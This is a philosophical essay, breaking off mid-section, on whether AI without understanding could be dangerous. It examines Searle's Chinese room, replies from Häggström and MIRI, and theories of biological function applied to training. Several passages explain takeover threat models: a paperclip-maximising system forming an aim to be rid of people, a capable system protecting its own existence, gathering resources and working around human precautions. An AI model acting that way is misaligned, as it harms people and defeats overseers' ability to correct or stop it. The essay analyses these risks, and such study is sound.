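# Can AI be dangerous without understanding? Goals and risk in the light of theories of biological function

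## Why would it matter whether a dangerous machine understands anything?

Philosophers of mind and researchers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether a machine that understands nothing could be dangerous. Machines already kill people when they break down or when someone uses them as weapons, so the dispute is about whether a machine without understanding could pursue an end of its own against the wishes of the people around it. Some philosophers hold that it could not, because a thing without understanding has no ends of its own. But many things in nature seem to have purposes and understand nothing. A heart is for pumping blood, and a virus's coat is for getting into cells, though nobody intended either. Theories of biological function try to explain how that is possible, so they are a useful test of claims about machines.

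The best-known argument for "no danger" comes from the American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025). In "What Your Computer Can't Know", published in The New York Review of Books in October 2014, he reviewed two books, one of them *Superintelligence*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that machines much more capable than people might pursue their objectives in ways that destroy humanity. Searle replied that computers "rising up and killing us, all by themselves" were no real danger, because they have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". In his view, people design computers to behave as if they had a psychology, but they have none.

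Searle allowed that a conscious programmer could build robots to kill every human in sight. Levine's *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords* likens that danger to the misuse of other tools, from fires to nuclear reactions. Searle's reassurance covers only machines that act of their own accord. Quillette's *Do Androids Dream?* (2025), an essay published about two months after his death, applies the ideas behind that reassurance to the AI of that time.

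### From the Chinese room to "no danger"

A much older thought experiment underlies the review. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) was answering claims made for programs from Yale that could take in a short story about a restaurant and answer questions about it. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burned to a crisp and he storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, such a program could answer "no", although the story doesn't say. Searle asked whether the program understood the story.

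Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. He knows no Chinese. The rules tell him which characters to hand out in response to those that come in, identifying them only by their shapes. If the rules are good enough, his answers will look just like a native speaker's, but he still will not understand a word. A computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so it does not understand Chinese either.

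The most common objection is that the man is only a part, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, leave the room, do everything in his head and still not understand Chinese. In *Can a robot be conscious?*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2016) replies that one body would then house two speakers, an English one who denies knowing any Chinese and a Chinese one who claims to know it. He sees no reason to believe only the English one.

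Searle also did not think that brain-like machinery would produce understanding. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990), he replaced the Chinese room with a "Chinese gym", a hall full of people who speak only English and who carry out by hand the operations of a neural network, the kind of system on which present language models run. One man with a rule book could compute step by step whatever the network computes in parallel, so if he does not understand Chinese by doing the computation, neither does the gym.

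If one joins the 1990 article to the 2014 review, the argument goes like this:

1. A computer program works on symbols by their shape alone.
2. Working on symbols by their shape is not enough to give them meaning. (The Chinese room supports this.)
3. So a machine does not come to have states with meaning just by running a program.
4. Real beliefs, desires and motives have meaning, and they are conscious or at least could become so.
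5. So a machine that just runs a program has no real beliefs, desires or motives.
6. Only a machine with real desires or motives could set out on its own to destroy people.
7. So no machine that just runs a program will set out on its own to destroy people.

Searle's conclusion in the 2014 review is narrower than its tone suggests. He denied that a program is enough by itself for thought, but he never held that only living tissue can think, and in 1990 he called that question "up for grabs". In the review he compared the brain with the heart. An artificial heart pumps blood without muscle tissue, whereas a computer model of a heart does not pump blood. On his account, therefore, a machine that duplicated the causal powers of a brain could have real malice.

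### What "understanding" means in each premise

The word "understand" covers several different things here, and the premises do not all rely on the same one.

*Content* is what an internal state represents, and it allows the state to be correct or mistaken. My neighbour's belief that the shop is open is mistaken if the shop is shut. *Comprehension* is the further ability to grasp what one's representations are about and to use that grasp flexibly in reasoning across many tasks. Someone who comprehends the word "hamburger" can order one, complain about one, and work out what a customer probably did with a burned one. *Consciousness* is inner experience, such as what it is like to be in pain, and a thermostat presumably has no inner experience.

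Understanding and consciousness seem separable, at least at first glance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that someone who rejects Searle's link between them could hold that a program creates understanding without consciousness. They could also hold that a robot might have the consciousness, beliefs and desires of a dog without understanding language.

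Premise 2, that working on shapes is not enough for meaning, is a claim about content. The man in the room plainly lacks comprehension of Chinese and any conscious sense of what he is writing, but it does not immediately follow that no state in the room represents anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Daniel Dennett accused Searle of confusing getting meaning out of symbols with getting an *awareness* of meaning out of them. Several philosophers hold that a state has content because of its causal links with the things it represents, whether or not the system is aware of having it. Searle rejects these theories. He holds that a computer's states have only derived meaning, like words on a page, which mean something because readers take them to.

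The Chinese room argument gives little support to premise 4, that a real desire must be conscious or able to become so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the 1980 argument does not directly support Searle's later move from understanding to consciousness. Yet in 2014 Searle based his case almost entirely on consciousness. He wrote of malicious motivation, "Without consciousness, there is no possibility of its being real." He also argued that Garry Kasparov had to be conscious of playing chess in order to play it, so Deep Blue, the computer that beat him, did not literally play chess. In *Higher Games*, published in MIT Technology Review, Dennett dismissed the claim that machines do not really play chess as "caviling".

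That leaves premise 6, that only a machine with real motives could set out to destroy people. If "real" means "conscious", the premise is very hard to defend, as the replies below show. If it means only "having content", the premise has some plausibility, since it is difficult to see how a machine could set out to destroy humanity without representing humanity in some way. None of the premises, as stated, relies on comprehension. This is odd, because a lack of comprehension is what would most obviously limit the harm a machine could do.

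### The chess program that wants its rooks on the c-file

In *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, Häggström grants for the sake of argument that Searle is right about the Chinese room and that no program gives a machine real desires, but he denies that this rules out a robot uprising.

Häggström starts from Searle's admission that a program on a silicon chip might in principle duplicate the complete outward behaviour of a human brain. In Searle's view, such a duplicate of a particular woman would have no beliefs or desires. It would still have to contain computational structures that correspond to hers and produce the same behaviour. Häggström calls these structures z-beliefs and z-desires, where the z stands for "zombie", a philosopher's word for a being that acts like a person but has no inner experience. The woman can form new desires, such as wanting Manchester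 United to win the league or wanting to wipe out humanity. Searle must therefore either accept that her duplicate can form the z-desire to wipe out humanity or take back his admission.

For readers who find brain duplicates too fanciful, Häggström turns to chess programs. A chess program looks ahead along many lines of play and gives a value to the position at the end of each. In the simplest designs the value is a weighted sum,

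V = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ,

where each f measures some feature of the position, such as the balance of pieces or the safety of the king, and each w is a number that fixes how much the feature counts. The programmers do not have to choose these numbers. The program plays a great many fast games against versions of itself, and the numbers shift towards values that seem to win. One result might be a high value for positions that combine certain pawn structures with both rooks on the c-file. The program will then tend to move its rooks there. Its ultimate z-desire is to win, and it has now formed a further z-desire, to double its rooks on the c-file, which no programmer gave it.

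The opponent faces rooks on the c-file whether the program desires to put them there or only z-desires it. In Häggström's words, the z prefix is "utterly inconsequential". He then applies the point to Bostrom's favourite example, a superintelligent machine programmed to produce as many paperclips as possible. The machine works out that people will get in the way, and it forms a z-desire to be rid of them as a means to more paperclips. If existing programs can pick up a preference about rooks that nobody wrote into them, why couldn't a far more capable one pick up a preference about people?

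A chess player would naturally find this objection decisive against the argument as Searle stated it, and it is hard to find a flaw in it. Searle's best answer is probably the one about simulation. In 1990 he remarked that a program that simulates digestion will not digest a pizza. But a program that simulates a chess player does produce chess moves, and a program that simulates a planner produces plans, which a robot or a bank's computer can carry out. Searle also argued in 2014 that, strictly speaking, machines do not even compute. The electrical changes in a pocket calculator are real, he argued, but they amount to addition only because people read them that way. *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence* (2017) calls this a semantic quibble. It is more than a quibble as a thesis about computation, but it does not make machines any safer, because the electrical changes move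 the robot's arm, and Searle agrees that they happen whatever anyone thinks.

### The reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Häggström attacks an inference. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, instead objects that Searle attacked a position Bostrom does not hold. Bostrom's worry was never that a machine would become conscious and learn to hate people. His book explicitly takes no position on consciousness, and in a footnote he sets aside the question of whether a machine could have "true intentionality" (genuine content) as apparently irrelevant.

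Bostrom has in mind a system that gets better and better at predicting what its actions will lead to and at choosing the actions that rank highest by some standard. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom MIRI quotes, described the problem mathematically. Suppose the state of the world depends on n variables and the system's objective depends on only k of them, with k smaller than n. The system will push any of the other n − k variables to an extreme if that improves the objective even slightly, and people may care a great deal about the variable it pushes. Russell added that a capable enough system will tend to protect its own existence and gather resources, since both help with almost any task. Neither description includes malice or experience.

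MIRI also gives a real case of harm without malice. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital made millions of automated trading decisions in forty-five minutes and cost the firm $440 million. MIRI draws a further comparison with invasive species, which can drive competitors to extinction without hating them or having evolved to attack them in particular, simply by being good at seizing limited resources.

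The two examples support slightly different claims. Knight Capital shows that code can do great damage without any motive. Searle could accept that, because the damage was an accident, like a bridge collapse. The invasive species is closer to what Bostrom fears. It persists and exploits what it finds because of what worked for its ancestors.

Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, makes the general point more bluntly, arguing that the danger of AI lies in its behaviour and that whether it is conscious is irrelevant. He quotes Searle as holding that if the inner processes are wrong, the resulting behaviour "is irrelevant", and thinks Searle has this backwards. That is a little unfair, since Searle was describing how to build an artificial brain, where inner processes do matter. But for someone a machine might harm, it is sensible to put behaviour first,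 as Hibbard does.

### What about a rockslide?

Neither reply explains what makes a z-desire anything like a desire. A rockslide can bury a village, and it tends strongly to reach the valley floor, but nobody supposes it has a z-desire to get there.

For Häggström, a z-desire in the brain duplicate is whatever structure corresponds to the real desire in the brain. The chess program has no such brain to correspond to, so the label seems to rest on the program's tendency to put its rooks on a certain file, and even very simple things have tendencies. Searle warned against this in 1980. People say that a door "knows" when to open because of its photoelectric cell, and that a thermostat "perceives" a change in temperature, but in his view such talk proves nothing, since people are merely extending their own purposes to their tools.

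The difference matters in practice. A strong enough wall will stop a rockslide, and the rocks will not search for a way around it. If an opponent blocks the c-file, however, the chess program switches to another plan for winning. Bostrom fears something that would treat people's precautions as one more obstacle to get around. So it would help to know what distinguishes the chess program from the rocks.

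Flexibility might distinguish the program from a rockslide, but it is not sufficient, because a river also finds its way round a boulder. Their histories could also distinguish them. The program favours doubled rooks because settings that favoured them won more often in earlier games, whereas no rock is on the hillside because earlier rocks reached the valley. Many philosophers of biology explain the purposes of hearts in a similar way, using the idea of selected-effects functions. On this view, a part's function is roughly the effect for which selection favoured earlier parts of its type. Such a history also seems to bring in a standard of success, so that a heart can fail at its job, whereas a rockslide that stops halfway has not failed at anything.

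Searle rejected this view. In a passage from his 1992 book *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, reproduced in *John Searle on Naturalizing Content*, he argued that beliefs and desires bring standards of truth and rationality with them, and that blind causes cannot supply such standards. He thought appeals to evolution do not help, because Darwin's achievement was to take purpose out of nature. The philosopher Fred Dretske agreed that adding machines do not literally add, but thought that the right history could give a system genuine content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he tied such content to natural selection and learning, which would apparently allow artificial systems that learn to have it. If Searle is right, the chess program and the rockslide differ only in complexity. If Dretske is right, a machine's history could settle whether it has purposes, and a lack of consciousness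 would not rule them out.

### Two routes from no understanding to safety

People who say that AI is safe because it understands nothing may mean either of two things, and they often mean both at once.

People who say a machine can't be dangerous without understanding may mean that such a machine has no real goals, and so nothing to pursue against anyone. This is the *motive route*, which Searle takes. It is a claim about what goals are, so no improvement in machines' performance could refute it. It depends on content or consciousness, whichever one thinks a goal requires. Or they may mean that a machine without understanding will be too limited to do much harm on its own, because it will fail in unfamiliar situations, misjudge people and lose track of long plans. This *capability route* depends on comprehension, and it is a forecast, which events can prove wrong.

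Searle could not easily take the capability route, because he had admitted that a program might match everything a human brain does outwardly. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, to whom MIRI was also replying, came closer to taking it. He argued that people greatly underestimate how hard it is to build a machine with intentions and an understanding of the world. He thought that, with spectacular luck, thirty years might bring AI with the intentionality of a lizard, and that robots using it would be useful tools. MIRI conceded that a machine might need something like human consciousness to match people at planning and at modelling other minds. That would join the two routes, but machines would then become conscious as they became capable, so it would be no reason to think them safe.

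The forecast has not held up well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by 2022 language models were writing essays and computer programs and could pass exams for entry to the learned professions. Defenders of the capability route can say that these systems comprehend something, but then the systems are no longer examples of machines without understanding. If defenders say instead that the systems comprehend nothing, then none of those tasks needs comprehension, which raises the question of which dangerous tasks do. Luciano Floridi, whose book Searle also reviewed, had already accepted the second description for ordinary technology. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, he wrote that machines "no cleverer than a toaster" outperform people at more and more tasks, largely because people have rebuilt the world to suit them. He agreed with Searle that digital systems cannot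 think, but he saw the pressing problem as what their surroundings were enabling them to do.

### How training works

Häggström's chess program acquired its tendency to double its rooks through a process of adjustment, and present AI systems acquire most of their features the same way. The argument about history and purpose depends only on the outlines of that process.

Most of these systems are neural networks, which are made up of many simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by *weights*, adds up the results and passes a number on. The weights, of which a large language model has billions, determine what the network does with any input, and nobody sets them by hand.

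*Gradient descent* is the usual way of finding good weights. A procedure measures the network's error on some examples, as a number L called the loss, and works out for each weight w how L would change if w rose slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss,

w_new = w − η · ∂L/∂w,

where η is the size of the step, and it repeats this a huge number of times.

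In *next-word prediction*, the first and longest stage of training for a language model, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next (strictly, every "token", which is a word or piece of a word). The loss is −log p, where p is the probability it assigned to the word that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.7 if that probability was 0.5, and about 4.6 if it was 0.01.

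*Supervised learning* is training on inputs paired with correct outputs, such as photographs with labels, or questions with good answers people have written. Developers commonly use it after next-word prediction to turn a model that continues any text into one that answers requests. Next-word prediction is similar, but the correct answers come from the text itself.

*Reinforcement learning* does not require a correct answer to copy. The system acts and receives a reward signal, and the training procedure changes the system to make rewarded behaviour more likely, much as the chess program's settings drift towards those that win. For language models, the reward may come from people's ratings of the answers or from an automatic test of whether code runs. The reward is a number that the procedure uses to adjust the network's weights, and in many cases the network never receives it as an input.

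## How can something have a purpose that nobody gave it?

A watch spring has a purpose because a watchmaker knew what springs do and put one in for that reason. The idea of the effect came before the spring. Nobody had such an idea before hearts existed, yet biologists say that the heart is there to pump blood, as if an effect of hearts could explain why there are hearts.

Philosophers of the 1950s and 1960s tried to remove the puzzle by turning such explanations into deductions. Carl Hempel considered the argument that an animal in working order must have a heart because it needs circulating blood. The conclusion does not follow, since an artificial pump would circulate the blood equally well. According to Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, the American philosopher Larry Wright made progress in 1973 partly by giving up the demand for a deduction. An explanation of why something is there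 only has to rule out some of the alternatives, and what the thing does can sometimes help with that.

### Wright's two conditions

For Wright, the function of X is Z when two conditions hold:

1. X is there because it does Z.
2. Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise. Both are consequences of having a heart, so both meet the second condition, but only pumping meets the first. Animals have hearts because hearts pump, and a silent heart would have served their ancestors just as well. A doctor with a stethoscope may save a patient's life by listening to the noise, but Wright insisted on distinguishing accidental benefits like this from functions.

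The analysis also covers watch springs, although there the "because" depends on a watchmaker's thinking. Wright did not tie "because" to design or to natural selection, and critics soon found cases that meet both conditions by luck.

*Wright on Functions* (Boorse, 1976) gives the best-known counterexample to Wright's conditions. A hose carrying gas springs a leak, and whoever comes to mend it breathes the gas and passes out. The leak is still there because it lets out gas, and letting out gas is a consequence of the leak. By Wright's conditions, the leak has the function of letting out gas, which almost nobody believes. Godfrey-Smith gives a version without people. A small rock in a fast stream holds up a larger one and would wash away if it did not. The small rock is there because it holds up the larger one, but that is not its function.

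The leak lasts, but nothing it does leads to another leak. Every heart, by contrast, stops within a lifetime, and hearts still exist only because animals with working ones left offspring that grew hearts of their own.

### Millikan's two clauses

The American philosopher Ruth Garrett Millikan made copying part of the definition. Her full account of "proper functions" takes up two chapters of a book she published in 1984, but Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, gives a rough version. An item A has F as a proper function if it meets one of two clauses:

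1. *Direct proper function.* A is a copy of earlier items, or a copy of a copy. Those earlier items actually did F, partly because of the properties that A shares with them through copying, and A exists because they did it.
2. *Derived proper function.* A is the product of some earlier device. In its circumstances, that device had F as a proper function, and in those circumstances it would normally get F done by producing something like A.

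A child's heart falls under the first clause. It has the structure of the child's ancestors' hearts, that structure enabled those hearts to pump, and the child would not exist if they had not pumped.

The second clause covers new things. A cuttlefish on an aquarium's tiled floor may take on a black-and-white pattern that no cuttlefish has worn before, so the pattern is not a copy of an earlier one. But the function of the system that controls its skin is to hide the animal, and in these surroundings the system normally does that by producing a pattern much like this one. The pattern's purpose is therefore to hide the cuttlefish on those tiles.

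The leak in the hose meets neither clause. It is not a copy of earlier leaks whose gas overcame the people trying to repair them, and it was not produced by a device whose job is to release gas. The rock in the stream fails both clauses for the same reasons.

Copying need not involve genes, and Millikan applies her definition to words, customs and tools as well as organs. In *Teleosemantics and the free energy principle*, Mann and Pain (2022) explain how it covers a rat that has learned to press a lever for food. Earlier presses brought food, which made the rat more likely to press again than to do something else, so the earlier presses are the "ancestors" of the present one. But Godfrey-Smith remarks that when an animal learns to use an inner state as a signal, it is very hard to see that state as a copy of anything, although Wright's looser formula fits the case well. The copying requirement,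 which rules out the leak, may therefore also exclude things that do have functions.

In the seventeenth century, William Harvey worked out what the heart is for without knowing about natural selection. Several philosophers, including Wright and Boorse, concluded that selection cannot be part of what the word "function" means. Millikan replies that her definition, like the chemist's definition of water as H₂O, is not meant to capture what people have in mind when they use the word. The chemist's definition is correct even though people recognised water long before there was any chemistry. She accepts that, on her definition, an exact double of a person, formed by chance from drifting molecules, would have a heart with no function.

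### Neander's definition

The philosopher Karen Neander agreed with Millikan that a thing's history determines its function, but thought it a mistake to defend this idea by setting aside what people mean by "function". *Functions as Selected Effects* (Neander, 1991) argues that conceptual analysis has an important place in the philosophy of science. For Neander, the relevant concept is the one used by present-day biologists, who, unlike Harvey, know about natural selection.

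Her definition is meant for physiology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) quotes it in full, and it comes to this. A proper function of an item X in an organism O is to do whatever

- items of X's type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of O's ancestors, and
- thereby caused natural selection to favour the genotype that X expresses.

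An organism's inclusive fitness is roughly its success in passing on its genes, including by helping relatives who carry them. The genotype is the genetic make-up behind the item.

The definition picks out one effect even when two always occur together. *Etiological Theories of Function* (Buller, 1998) gives the example of a polar bear's coat, which is both warm and heavy. Every bear with a warm coat also had a heavy one, so the two traits spread at the same rate. But selection favoured the coats because their warmth kept bears alive. The weight did not help bears survive and was a by-product, like the noise of the heart.

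Neander's wording requires that selection actually favoured the trait. Buller points out that some of Millikan's formulations require only that the trait was heritable and helped the organism's ancestors to reproduce. A trait can meet this weaker requirement without meeting Neander's. Suppose that a chemical step in making sperm has never varied, because the mutation that would change it has never occurred. Selection has then had no variants to act on, so on the stronger reading the step has no function, even though every animal in the line exists because of it. Buller prefers the weaker reading, and in this case it is hard to disagree with him.

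### Hearts that cannot pump

A theory of function should explain why a heart too diseased to pump still has the function of pumping. Theories that define function by history can do this fairly easily, because their definitions don't depend on what this particular heart can do. For Millikan, the diseased heart has this function because it is a copy of hearts that pumped. For Neander, it has the function because it belongs to a type whose earlier members helped their owners by pumping.

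Derived functions can also go unfulfilled. If the cuttlefish's skin control misfires and covers the animal in bright stripes, the stripes still have the function of hiding it, even though they don't.

Wright has more trouble here, since it seems false that a heart that cannot pump is there because it pumps. The natural repair is to say it is there because earlier hearts pumped, but Wright denied that his formula meant this. Millikan complains that Wright never explained how a fact about what hearts do now could cause them to be there now.

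A thing can have a purpose that things of its kind usually fail to achieve. Most performances of a mating display may attract no mate, but attracting one is still what the display is for. So it is not enough to define a faulty heart as one that cannot do what hearts usually do. Resemblance to working examples doesn't determine a thing's purpose either. A piece of driftwood shaped exactly like an oar is not an oar, and a can opener built on an entirely new principle is still a can opener even if it has never opened a can.

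We also seem to need history to say when a thing ought to work. A mouse is disposed to run from cats in normal conditions, but not under water or just after swallowing cyanide. Normal conditions are plausibly those in which running from cats helped earlier mice to survive. They cannot be the average conditions for mice because, as Millikan observes, if somebody threw every mouse but one into outer space, the average conditions would be those of outer space, where the remaining mouse would mainly be disposed to explode.

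### Penguins and recent history

A penguin's distant ancestors flew, and selection favoured their forelimbs for flying. If any past selection were enough to give a trait a function, flight would still be a function of the penguin's flippers, and every penguin would be a defective flier. Biologists do not talk that way about flippers, or about the tiny wings of the emu.

Paul Griffiths and Godfrey-Smith therefore proposed that only *recent* selection counts. On this "modern history" view, a part's function is the effect that has recently kept it in the population. Penguins' flippers are for swimming rather than flying because swimming is how their forelimbs have helped them survive in recent times. The view also allows for parts whose function has changed. Feathers may first have spread because they kept animals warm, but they can now be for flight as well.

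*Proper Function and Recent Selection* (Schwartz 1999) describes Griffiths's criterion for how long a period counts as "recent". The period must be long enough that, at the expected rate of mutation, a trait that had become useless would have begun to decay by now, as the eyes of cave-dwelling animals do.

Schwartz objects that a useful trait may not have undergone any recent selection for its use. Selection requires inherited differences, and a vital trait may hardly vary. Even where a trait does vary, the worse versions may die out for reasons unrelated to that use. To confirm that a gene called Syk helps mice make B cells, which are part of the immune system, researchers bred mice without it. Most died before birth or just after, apparently because the gene also matters for blood vessel growth. Selection may therefore be preserving the gene only because of its role in blood vessel growth,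 in which case, on the modern history view, helping to make B cells would not be one of its functions.

Schwartz proposes splitting the requirement in two. Selection must have favoured the trait for doing F, however long ago, and the trait must recently have helped its owners survive and reproduce by doing F. Under this rule, too, penguin flippers lose the function of flight. This seems the better rule, because biologists can often tell whether a part has been useful lately but can seldom tell whether selection has recently acted on it.

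### Cummins's alternative

All these theories assume that a thing's function helps explain why it is there. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, rejected that assumption. In his view, scientists talk about functions to explain how a system does what it does. An assembly line can build a car because one worker can fit the doors, another can fit the wheels, and so on in the right order. A worker's function on the line is whatever the worker does that helps explain how the line can build a car.

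In general, the function of x in a system s is to φ, relative to an analysis of how s is able to ψ, if

- x is able to φ in s, and
- the analysis adequately explains how s is able to ψ, partly by citing x's ability to φ.

The heart's function in the circulatory system is to pump, because pumping helps the system carry food and oxygen round the body. This is a *causal-role function*, and the heart would have it whatever its history.

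One could also explain how the circulatory system makes its characteristic noise, and on that analysis thumping would be a function of the heart. Cummins thinks the analysis is too trivial to justify calling thumping a function. He thinks an analysis is worth giving when the parts do something much simpler than the whole, and different in kind, so that most of the explanation lies in how they work together. A noise made up of thumps hardly meets these conditions. He admits that this makes functions a matter of degree.

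He also argued against using evolution to explain why organs are there. Single-celled freshwater creatures have a small sac, the contractile vacuole, which pumps out the water that seeps in. Some of their marine relatives have one too, although water tends to seep out of them. He argued that both have the sac because their genes specify it, and that genes mutate whether or not the result would be useful. Selection, he said, can only remove the bad genetic plans that mutation produces.

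That is right about a single mutation, but it is misleading about a complex organ such as a heart, which needs a great many mutations in the same line of descent. Selection multiplies the animals that carry the early mutations, which makes it far more likely that the later ones will arise in an animal that can use them. Selection therefore helps to explain why there are hearts at all. The marine vacuole, like the penguin's flipper, may be a part inherited from ancestors that needed it for a job it no longer does.

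Malfunction is the harder question for Cummins, because he says that if something's function in a system is to pump, it must be able to pump there. A diseased heart that cannot pump therefore does not have that function, and so cannot fail at it. Millikan concludes that he has defined what it is to function *as* a pump, not what it is to be *for* pumping. She adds that his definition arguably gives clouds the function of producing rain in the water cycle, although clouds are not for anything.

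Godfrey-Smith thinks Cummins's account can allow for malfunction. A part malfunctions if it cannot do what other parts of its type do when they contribute to the system's abilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers similarly treat malfunction as functioning in a statistically unusual way, while others say that biology can do without the notion. Millikan would ask what puts a faulty heart in the same type as sound ones. A defender of Cummins could answer that anatomy and descent do, without mentioning what hearts were ever good for. That seems a fair answer, though it works less well for mating displays, where most members of the type fail.

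The two kinds of function are probably compatible. Godfrey-Smith accepts both but wants to keep them strictly apart, because historical functions explain why a part is there and Cummins's functions explain how a system works. Buller goes further and argues that the historical theories depend on Cummins's. To say that polar bears survived because their coats were warm, a biologist has to analyse how bears stay alive and what the coat contributes. But only the historical kind makes sense of the idea that a part has a purpose and may fail to fulfil it.

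### Are functions only in the eye of the observer?

Searle, who held that Darwin had taken purpose out of nature, thought that people add even this historical kind of purpose. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), he argued that nature contains causes but no functions, and that people assign functions according to what they value. They say the heart's function is to pump blood because they take it for granted that survival is good. If they cared above all about glorifying God with thumping noises, they would say its function was to thump, and the noisiest heart would be the best.

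This is plausible for tools. In *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, Ramana, Steve and John consider whether a hammer is still for driving nails once its owner uses it only as a doorstop. Steve thinks most philosophers would say there is no deep fact about this and the answer depends on what people intend, but most would not say the same of hearts and eyes. Searle's point also has some force against Cummins, since somebody has to choose which ability of the system to analyse.

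This objection has much less force against a historical theory. If everybody started worshipping the heart's thumping tomorrow, animals would still have hearts because earlier hearts pumped blood, and the noise would still have done nothing to help. Harvey discovered what the heart is for, and others could have shown him to be wrong with evidence, but not by a vote or a change of taste.

Searle argued, as he had about beliefs and desires, that blind causes cannot supply a standard. Defenders of the historical view mostly accept part of this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they take the standard a function sets to be a description, not a command. A malfunctioning heart is one that does not do what got hearts copied, and it does not follow that anyone ought to mend it. If a real purpose must carry a value, Searle is right, but his point is narrower than he wanted, because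 hearts, unlike rockslides, have a history of being copied for what they do, whether or not anyone is watching.

The line between having a function and lacking one may still be blurred. In the dialogue, Steve takes Dennett to hold that there are no deep facts about function anywhere, not even in living things. When the first small wings were turning into gliding surfaces, there was no moment at which gliding became their function. A historical theorist can accept this and still hold that gliding did become their function, just as French is a real language even though there was no first moment at which people spoke it.

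### A virus's way in

The coronavirus that causes COVID-19 is covered in protein spikes. A spike binds to a molecule called ACE2 on the surface of a human cell, which lets the virus fuse with the cell and insert its genes. The cell then makes new viruses, including their spikes. The spike's function is to get the virus into cells, even though nobody gave it that function and most people who study the spike want it to fail.

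Binding to cells is the spike's function by Wright's conditions, since the spikes are there because they bind, and the binding is a result of their being there. Unlike the leak in the hose, the spikes also meet Millikan's first clause. New spikes are copies of earlier ones, and they exist because the earlier ones got their viruses into cells. Neander's definition fits too, if we stretch "organism" to include something that cannot reproduce without a cell. Binding helped the virus's ancestors reproduce, so selection favoured the genes for spikes that bind.

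The modern history view fits the spike better than it fits most organs. An infected person's cells produce enormous numbers of viruses, some with copying errors, and the viruses that bind badly leave few descendants, so Schwartz's worry about a lack of recent variation hardly arises.

For Cummins, the spike's function depends on the system and the ability under study. In an account of how the virus infects people, its function is to bind to cells. In an account of how an infected body defends itself, its function is to mark the virus for the immune system, which recognises the virus largely by its spikes. Both are causal-role functions, but only binding to cells is what the spike is for, because being recognised never helped a virus replicate.

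A badly folded spike protein that cannot bind still has the function of binding under the historical definitions, just as a diseased heart still has the function of pumping. The spike has no such function under Cummins's definition, though he could follow Godfrey-Smith and call it faulty by comparison with other spikes.

The definitions limit the harm a part can do to the system it belongs to, but not the harm it can do to a patient. Buller describes a fruit fly gene called segregation distorter, which in males wrecks the sperm that carry its rival. It ends up in 95 to 99 per cent of the working sperm of a male with one copy, while males with two copies are sterile or die young. The gene persists because it wrecks sperm, yet biologists do not call this its function. Godfrey-Smith therefore added the requirement that a part contribute to the fitness of the larger system it belongs to. The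 spike meets that requirement because it belongs to the virus and contributes to the virus's fitness. The patient is only part of the virus's surroundings, so harm to the patient does not disqualify the spike from having a function, just as harm to a mouse does not disqualify a cat's teeth.

Lung damage is mostly a by-product of what the spike does, like the noise of the heart. A virus that spread just as well without making anyone ill would have spikes with the same function. A patient can therefore be harmed because the spikes work as they should, even though harm is not part of their purpose.

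The spike binds to ACE2 because their shapes and electrical charges fit together, so it doesn't need to represent a cell. If researchers flood a sample with loose copies of ACE2, many of the spikes bind to those instead, and fewer viruses get into cells. Those spikes fail to perform their function, but this isn't a mistake, because they never represented the loose molecules as cells or as anything else.

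## Does training give an AI system functions?

The coronavirus's spike has a function because viruses with working spikes left more copies of themselves. A neural network in training leaves no copies, because gradient descent alters a single network a little at a time. If functions require copying, as they do under Millikan's first clause, training doesn't seem to be the kind of history that produces them. But if a thing can have a function because what it does keeps it in place, training may produce millions of functions.

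### One step of training

A very small example has two actions, A and B. The system stores a number for each, a and b, and chooses A with probability

P(A) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ).

Both numbers start at 0, so each action has a probability of 0.5. A earns a reward of 1 and B earns nothing. Suppose the system happens to choose A. A standard rule in reinforcement learning, the *policy gradient*, then shifts the numbers in the direction that makes the chosen action more likely, in proportion to the reward. With a learning rate of 1 (the η of ordinary gradient descent), the new numbers are

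a = 0 + 1 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5

b = 0 − 1 × 1 × 0.5 = −0.5

and P(A) rises to about 0.73. If the system had chosen B, the reward of 0 would have cancelled the change. A second rewarded A would take the probability to about 0.82.

After the action is over, the training step retains a stronger tendency to do A, stored as two changed numbers, because A brought the reward. Suppose A switches on a lamp with a loud click, and a light sensor sends the reward. A causes both the light and the click, but the reward would have come without the click. The click is therefore a by-product, like the thump of the heart, and the tendency is stronger because A lights the lamp.

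This meets Wright's two conditions, but so does the leak in the gas hose. Anyone who thinks that training confers functions has to identify a relevant difference between training and the leak.

### Learning as stabilisation

In *Functions for Representation*, a chapter of *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) calls a process *stabilising* if producing an outcome in the past makes the system more likely to produce it again. He finds three such processes throughout the animal kingdom: natural selection, learning, and contributing to an animal's own survival. His example is a mountain chickadee, a small bird that hides food and comes back for it. Finding hidden food has kept this bird alive, taught her to keep looking for it, and helped her ancestors to leave offspring. Shea holds that any one of these would be enough to make getting food a function of her behaviour, so a function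 does not need an evolutionary history.

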